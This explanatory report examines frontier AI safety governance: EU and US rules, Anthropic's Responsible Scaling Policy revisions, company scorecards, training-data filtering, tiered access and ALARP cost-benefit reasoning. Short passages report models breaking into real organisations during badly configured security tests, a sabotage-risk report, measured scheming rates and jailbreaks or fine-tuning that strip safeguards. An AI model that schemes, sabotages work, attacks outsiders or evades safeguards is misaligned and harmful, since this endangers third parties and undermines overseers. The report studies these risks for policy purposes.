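The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a real limit. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, or use other suitable criteria. They must explain why the risks in each tier would be acceptable and leave a margin for error. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The code does not set the acceptable level, so two companies could comply with very different tiers.

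California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it does not set a maximum probability. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their capability thresholds, and they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation if they don't follow it. They can still loosen a threshold, but they must publish the new framework and their reasons within 30 days of any material change.

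California's definition of catastrophe covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An attack that killed 100 people would count under the law, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrates on harm to thousands. OpenAI says its wider safety measures also cover less severe harms. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published separately in May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with the Californian law and the European code. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, so OpenAI's response to the new legal duties still rests largely on thresholds it wrote itself.

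New York nearly set a legal limit on risk. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

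These rules resemble a law that requires every factory to choose an emissions limit, publish it and obey it. That is better than a private promise, because a regulator can punish a company for breaking its own rule and the public can compare companies' limits. But a company that sets a strict threshold takes on more legal risk than one that sets a loose threshold, because each is legally bound by its own rule. Unless a regulator sets a minimum standard, such a law may reward companies for promising less.

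## What have AI companies' voluntary commitments and goals achieved?

Anthropic is the most useful company to study because it has made both kinds of voluntary promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of limits, with a promise to stop if safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced much of that with public goals. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and 11 others have adopted similar ones.

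### The promise to pause

The early versions consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain capability, then Anthropic had to have certain safeguards. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of this type, had four thresholds:

| If a model could | Then Anthropic needed |
|---|---|
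| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3: protection against persistent misuse and against theft by most attackers other than states |
| Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4, which it had not yet defined |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level |
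| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |

If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the policy also allowed Anthropic to use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also promised not to train further models that were at least as capable. If a model reached that level of capability during training, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and shown that the standard was sufficient. Only inadequate security could trigger this pause, so missing misuse filters would have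 delayed a release but not training.

Anthropic dropped this rule in February 2026, along with the broader promise behind it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. ASL-3 safeguards had been in place since May 2025, so the change mattered mainly for the next level. The old policy would have required security against theft by states for a model that dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic now recommends such security for the whole industry but may go ahead without it.

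The old promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cases where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this exception depended on a rival's conduct, whereas Anthropic may now cross a threshold first.

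### Goals, reports and competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the structure of version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks every developer should do.

Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that neither users backed by powerful states nor the developer's own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee that its models will be safe. It makes a firmer promise about weapons that novices could make, committing to keep protections at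 least as strong as ASL-3.

The policy requires two regular publications. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments", but it will report its progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company assesses residual risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

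Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic must have removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

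Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
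| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In the second part of his commentary, thezvi notes that this leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

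### Nine versions in three years

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Defined safeguards by their results instead of listing specific measures |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
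| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with goals, reports and conditional promises |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated research, and that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated research again; limited who must receive completely unredacted reports |

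Not every revision loosened the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) limited its threshold for new weapons to those that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The threshold now covers weapons that could do comparable damage, although a model meets it only if it can also replace scarce, world-leading experts.

The threshold for automated research has been harder to define. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress, and Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

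Version 3.4 compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly to research. Suppose progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI, and AI doubles it. The overall pace is then unchanged, so the threshold is not crossed under this test, even though AI accounts for half the progress. Anthropic uses this test because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating. A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

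### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the original approach in 2023 and led the development of version 3.0, argues that limits drove useful work on safeguards when Anthropic could realistically meet them. He says more distant limits were out of reach and put pressure on the company to underestimate its models. In his view, the evidence also leaves a "grey zone" in which nobody can show whether risk is low or high, so crossing a threshold does not persuade others to act. He adds that a company that stops alone may not make the world safer.

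The best evidence that limits are useful is Anthropic's work to meet ASL-3. The company built classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky believes it would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. The work required cooperation from people with other priorities. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply, sales staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and firms that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to apply the same protections. A public requirement made it harder for any of them to put the work off.

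Karnofsky is less sure about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to restrict how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes a large model harder to steal. He thinks this was probably worthwhile, but worries that the company neglected more ordinary improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

This is largely Anthropic's own account, and nobody knows what the company would have done without the policy. Announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that some other companies adopted similar filters for biological weapons, and credits its own example. But growing concern about more capable models might have led all these companies, including Anthropic, to build such filters anyway.

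Thezvi sees the success of the early limits as a reason to keep them. He doubts that the embarrassment of missing a goal will motivate a company as much as the prospect of having to stop. Karnofsky accepts that the incentive is weaker in this respect, but thinks staff responded mainly to a public goal that their leaders supported. He also expects people to work harder towards specific, achievable goals than towards abstract, unachievable ones. The industrial programmes described earlier lend some support to both views. Clear, measurable goals seem to have helped, but companies often feared regulation too.

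### Limits that were out of reach

Anthropic expected its higher thresholds to require protection against theft by states. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security that could stop the most capable states' highest-priority operations was "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. He saw no realistic way to meet the requirements in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

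Karnofsky thinks this had two bad effects. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste effort or make small improvements and hope that the deadline didn't arrive. Everyone also knew that declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could badly damage the company, which created pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he says he felt the pressure.

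On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the entry-level threshold and kept only a much higher one.

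Karnofsky could say that the old rule required a yes or no answer when the evidence supported neither, while a critic could say that Anthropic abolished a threshold just as it was becoming hard to deny that a model had reached it. The timing does not prove bad faith, because Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for a year and Anthropic still published the sabotage report.

A critic whom thezvi cites draws the harsher conclusion that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure capabilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. Anthropic could have kept the limit and had outsiders judge whether a model had crossed it. Karnofsky wants more outside review but thinks it risky to give reviewers that much influence before anyone has experience with the process. He also says qualified organisations without ties to Anthropic or its staff are hard to find.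 Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create such organisations.

Williams and Freund nevertheless accept much of Karnofsky's case. They compare three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. In their view, the first would have left Anthropic behind its competitors, and the second would have rewarded it for claiming that its models added little risk. They prefer the third, though their initial reaction to the new policy was negative.

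### The grey zone

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. But in biology, neither easy tests nor laboratory work could settle whether the risk was high or low. By the time a large trial that Anthropic supported ended, more powerful models were available.

Karnofsky concludes that there was never a single line early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince everyone else. In comments that thezvi quotes, Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models, warns that without such lines there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. He also takes the new policy as a sign that methods for assessing risk are falling behind the models.

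The grey zone makes it harder to persuade others of a model's risk, but it doesn't reduce that risk. Suppose experts think a model is equally likely to add nothing or 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a biological attack. They can't show that the risk is high or that it is low, but the expected increase in yearly risk is half a percentage point, or one extra attack every 200 years on average. Anthropic's old rule for doubtful cases took account of this expected risk.

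Version 3.4 still asks developers to make strong arguments for safety at the highest capabilities, which in principle puts the burden of proof on them. But thezvi asks who decides whether an argument is strong. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, usually make the final decision. Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what makes a good argument and says outside bodies should eventually decide. Until they do, two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

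### Would it help to stop alone?

Anthropic says it made the change because total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, it argues, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training.

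Suppose each of Anthropic's users adds 1 unit of risk, while each user of a less careful competitor adds 3. If Anthropic withholds a model from 100 users, it removes 100 units, but each user who switches to the competitor adds back 3. Withholding the model therefore reduces total risk only if fewer than a third of the users switch. If 50 switch, for example, they add back 150 units, and total risk rises by 50.

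The example leaves out how a pause might affect other people's beliefs. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments or other companies to act. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk, while defending the decision to proceed, would have the same effect. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate, a lone pause would instead make Anthropic look alarmist, encourage its competitors and leave it with less influence.

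Neither side can cite a real case, and the answer probably depends on the circumstances. A pause would be more persuasive after an obvious accident than after an ambiguous biology test result. Karnofsky accepts that stopping unilaterally could sometimes be right, but he does not trust anyone to specify the conditions in advance.

Other critics object that Anthropic treats the political climate as something it can't change. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, argued in a reply to Karnofsky that developers have a responsibility to build political support by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point, writing that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. The company promises to describe such efforts in its Risk Reports when it relies on the argument that other models are already dangerous,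 but it could meet that requirement with very little lobbying.

### How firm was the old promise?

Part of the anger at version 3.0 was about trust. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but some employees had described the promise to pause in much stronger terms. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", in an exchange reproduced by thezvi. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

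Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls unworkable. He objects that the company benefited from a promise it should never have made, because the promise made working there more respectable among people worried about AI. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, agreed that he and others had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

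The episode makes every later voluntary promise less valuable, including those in version 3.4. If a company can withdraw a promise once it becomes difficult to keep, outsiders should rely on it mainly when it is easy to keep. Anthropic did at least announce the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and even thezvi gives it credit for that.

### What the roadmap asks for

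The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a set of goals for safeguards and research. It does not require Anthropic to minimise dangerous capabilities, or to keep reducing the total risk from its models. The company could meet every goal while releasing much more capable models each year, and the remaining risk could rise if capability grew faster than the safeguards improved. According to thezvi, the first roadmap included these target dates:

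| Target date | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | A policy roadmap for governments |
| 1 October 2026 | Systematic checks that Claude follows its "constitution", the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave |
| 1 January 2027 | World-class internal testing of safeguards, automated investigation of attacks, and progress towards an "eyes on everything" record of AI development |
| 1 July 2027 | Broad improvements in security |

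Some of these goals are much easier to check than others. Anthropic wants its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Someone could check this by counting what each group finds. But almost any progress would satisfy the goal of "moving towards" complete records.

On 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. Both achievements were early steps, since starting a research project does not yet make a model harder to steal and a report reduces risk only if somebody acts on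 it.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had also missed some requirements of its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded by tracking the gaps in its tests more carefully and by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

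There may have been good reasons for both changes. Anthropic said that rushing tests made them worse, and that nobody could yet reliably predict a safety margin. But outsiders could detect these failures only because the first policy contained numbers. A company that promises a "strong argument" can nearly always claim to have made one, but it would have to admit missing a deadline by three days.

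### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic paused some of its work within months of dropping its promise to pause. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

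No fixed rule required Anthropic to take either step. The old policy probably would not have required them either, since its rule on pausing training concerned inadequate protection against theft, not models that attacked outsiders. This is evidence that companies sometimes stop without a rule forcing them to. It also fits Karnofsky's claim that nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that call for a pause.

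But these pauses were partial and followed an embarrassing failure, so they hurt Anthropic far less than halting its most advanced training while competitors continued would have. After version 3.0 came out, thezvi promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly harmed itself by doing so. Going without some training environments for a few weeks is a weak test of his prediction that it wouldn't.

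### Scoring companies' promises

In 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and reporting risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

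A zero here means researchers found no public evidence of the required practice. A company might protect its weights well without saying so, partly to avoid helping thieves. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how well they protect their models. Disclosure still matters, because the public has little reason to trust a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

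*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies could improve considerably by copying one another, since a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

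These grades predate version 3.0 and assess companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A detailed promise to pause would normally count in a policy's favour, but Karnofsky doubts that such a policy would make any leading AI company pause unilaterally for long. If he is right, a company could score well by promising a pause it would not carry out, and lose marks by admitting that it wouldn't.

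An overall score also cannot be converted into a level of risk. On a scale that counts eight commitments equally, a company that fully meets seven but does nothing to protect its model weights scores 87.5 per cent. A thief could then copy the model and remove its safeguards, which would make much of the company's other work useless. Scores also do not reflect how capable the models are, so a company's score can stay the same while its models become ten times better at finding software flaws and the risk rises.

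The latest promises rely more on outside checks. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is not legally enforceable, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor with access to a company's systems could find out things that researchers can't learn from public documents, such as whether the model weights are secure. The audits' effect will depend on what the auditors may see and publish, and on whether a company must act on a bad report.

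## What would a duty to keep reducing AI risk require?

Most company policies allow a developer to stop reducing risk once it has met its own standard. A regulator who wanted to require more would first have to choose what the developer must reduce: the model's dangerous capabilities, people's access to them, or the risk that remains after safeguards. Developers already have ways to reduce all three.

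### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge afterwards, by training the model to refuse certain requests. But the knowledge stays in the model, and anyone who can download the model can undo the refusals with a little extra training, called fine-tuning. Filtering removes hazardous documents from the collection before pretraining, so the model never learns from them.

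In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their filter first searched each document for blocklisted words, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small AI classifier could then read the rest and separate documents about hazardous biology from those that only shared its vocabulary. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

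For most of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, 8.4 per cent of the documents. In the final phase, they used the classifier, which cut the share discarded from 9.4 to 5 per cent.

Filters discard so many harmless documents because hazardous ones are rare. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which a million are hazardous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the hazardous documents but also 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It removes 950,000 hazardous documents and about 20 million harmless ones, and misses 50,000 hazardous ones.

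The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

This is still weak protection in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such an attack would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless substitute they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

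Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reduced a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

That is about three fewer correct answers in every hundred. The model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, programming or prose. When the researchers made the filter too strict, it mainly lost knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, so whoever sets the filter also decides how much useful scientific knowledge to give up.

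Developers can preserve more useful knowledge by filtering training data more finely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the related subject of biology. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The finer filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

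Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, although the largest tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in models that learn from proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. The researchers concluded that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

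Filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant passage, the models could answer questions about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can pick up a habit such as writing insults from almost any part of it. If so, filtering would probably do little to limit a model's hacking ability, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

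Nobody knows how strict future filters will have to be. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists unanswered questions, including whether models can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless data and whether models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. A filter that was strict enough for one model might therefore be too weak for the next.

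A duty to reduce capability would mostly affect the next model, because a developer can't filter the data of a model it has already trained. Filtering is like the shielding in a nuclear plant, which is much cheaper to include in the design than to add later. The duty would also be hard to enforce from outside. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies could filter their data but "who knows if they do it". OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of a model it released for download.

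### Giving different people different access

A developer can keep a capability and limit who may use it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but classifiers check the requests and pass some to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards.

| Who | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
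|---|---|---|
| The public, using Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers most of them |
| Approved cyber defenders, using Mythos 5 | The full model answers | Safeguards remain |
| Approved biology researchers (planned at launch) | Safeguards remain | The full model answers |

Passing a flagged request to an older model makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. This allows the developer to set stricter filters. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered them on average, but that figure doesn't show which users are most affected. If 2 per cent of users were biologists and the filters interrupted half of their sessions, the average would rise by only one percentage point, but the model would be much less useful for biology.

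People can also get past the barrier between the two groups. Outside testers, who were offered rewards for success, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards in general. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before many people use them. To help with this, it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days.

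Tiered release does not automatically reduce risk over time. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme for defenders, began in April with about 50 partners and announced about 150 more in June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company planned to let more organisations apply, although Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported no clear timeline.

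Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off under a minimisation duty. Suppose 20 people at each partner can use the model, and 1 person in 10,000 would misuse it or lose their password to someone who would. The expected number of dangerous users is 0.1 with 50 partners, 0.4 with 200 partners, and 1,000 with 10 million members of the public. Restricting access to partners therefore removes nearly all the exposure, but expanding from 50 to 200 partners still quadruples what is left. The expansion would be justified if the extra 150 organisations fixed enough security flaws to outweigh the added exposure.

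A duty to keep reducing risk would also restrict how the developer relaxes its filters. Anthropic said it wanted to narrow Fable's filters as soon as possible so that they would block fewer harmless requests. Under this duty, it could do so freely only if the number of dangerous requests getting through did not rise.

Controlled access at least lets a developer correct a mistake. Anthropic later suspended access to both models and then restored it, which it could not have done if people had downloaded their own copies.

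### Improving safeguards against a baseline

A regulator needs a starting figure before it can require safeguards to keep improving. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a training technique from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the share of forbidden requests that the model failed to refuse fell by about four-fifths between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A minimisation goal would require the next model to improve on figures like these.

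A fixed test soon becomes unreliable, however, because developers train their models on similar attacks. Suppose last year's model let through 10 per cent of the attacks in a test and this year's lets through 4 per cent, a cut of 60 per cent. Outside testers then write new attacks that nobody at the company has seen and try them on both models. The old model lets through 30 per cent and the new one 18 per cent, a cut of 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is probably the better estimate, and 18 per cent becomes the baseline for next year.

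The score would also have to give more weight to more dangerous requests. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by blocking a thousand requests about picking locks while still helping someone grow a pathogen. King and Lenox handled a similar problem by weighting each factory's emissions by toxicity, which chemists had measured. Weights for AI misuse would depend much more on judgement.

### What ALARP would require

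A baseline shows whether a developer has improved, but not whether it has done enough. One test for that is ALARP, the British rule that a company must reduce risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, applied the rule to an AI system that inspects X-ray images of welds. Some of them work for the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces ALARP in Britain. They tested the system on 246 images, and it detected no defect in 2 of the 64 cracked welds. On the paper's assumed costs, a failure caused by a crack costs about £49,000 on average, so these misses cost an average of about £1,500 across the 64 cracked welds. Having a person check an image costs £350.

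But the system rarely raised a false alarm about a sound weld, so having people check every image would waste money if most welds were sound. As a compromise, the researchers considered having people check only the images that the system flags for serious damage. If all the defects were cracks, this was the cheapest option when more than 87.2 per cent of welds were sound. The calculation works because engineers can test the system on real cracks and estimate what a failed weld costs, but developers of frontier AI have no comparable record of catastrophes.

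The following figures for frontier AI are therefore invented. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth $5 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $50 million a year on it.

Now suppose experts can say only that the chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The most the developer would have to spend could then be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million. The table applies the same test to three measures, assuming the developer considers them in order and adopts each one the rule requires.

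| Measure | Cut in remaining risk | Yearly cost | Most it must spend if the chance is 1 in 100,000 | If 1 in 10,000 | If 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring | 50% | $2 million | $5 million: must adopt | $50 million: must adopt | $500 million: must adopt |
| A second filter | 40% | $15 million | $2 million: may skip | $20 million: must adopt | $200 million: must adopt |
| Vetted customers only | 90% | $200 million | $4.5 million: may skip | $27 million: may skip | $270 million: must adopt |

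The developer should buy better monitoring whatever the true chance of harm is, but whether it may sell the model to the public depends on which expert is right. Minimisation therefore still requires an estimate of risk, except for the cheapest measures, which a developer could adopt while the argument about the others continued.

Using the middle estimate would be a mistake. If the three chances in the table are equally likely, their average is about 1 in 2,700, and the most the developer would have to spend to halve the risk is $185 million, not $50 million. The highest estimate dominates the average because it is a hundred times the lowest. The wide range of estimates also makes research valuable. A study showing that the chance was 1 in 100,000 could save the developer $200 million a year by letting it keep its public customers.

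### Lost benefits and the lack of a stopping point

Critics of minimisation can point out that much dangerous knowledge is also useful, so a rule that always pushes towards less of it will eventually harm science. ALARP partly answers this by taking a measure's downsides into account. But the factor of 10 is a problem when those downsides fall on the public. Suppose stricter filters would prevent one expected death a year from misuse, but would delay medical research that would have saved five people a year. With a factor of 10, ALARP would require the filters, and on balance four more people would die each year.

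The factor makes sense when a company weighs its own money against other people's safety. A version for AI should therefore apply it to the developer's spending and lost profits, but weigh lives against lives equally. Tiered access would often reduce the conflict by letting approved scientists keep the capability. Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. Maiwald and colleagues note that this could produce two models, one that has the knowledge, for trusted users, and one that lacks it, for everyone else.

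Minimisation can end, despite a related complaint that it never does. Under ALARP, a developer may stop when the cost of every remaining measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and has to reconsider only when the costs, the risks or the available safeguards change. Koessler and colleagues report the view that ALARP may keep companies reducing risk continuously. But the American nuclear regulator says a similar rule turned into pressure to make every available reduction. A regulator could guard against this by publishing the disproportion factor and accepting a developer's decision to stop if its calculations were sound. AI developers would probably still have to reconsider often, because models and safeguards change every few months.

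### Extinction and cost-benefit reasoning

Some people worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. If that outcome is infinitely bad, any chance of it has an infinite expected loss. ALARP would then require every measure that reduced the chance at all, whatever it cost.

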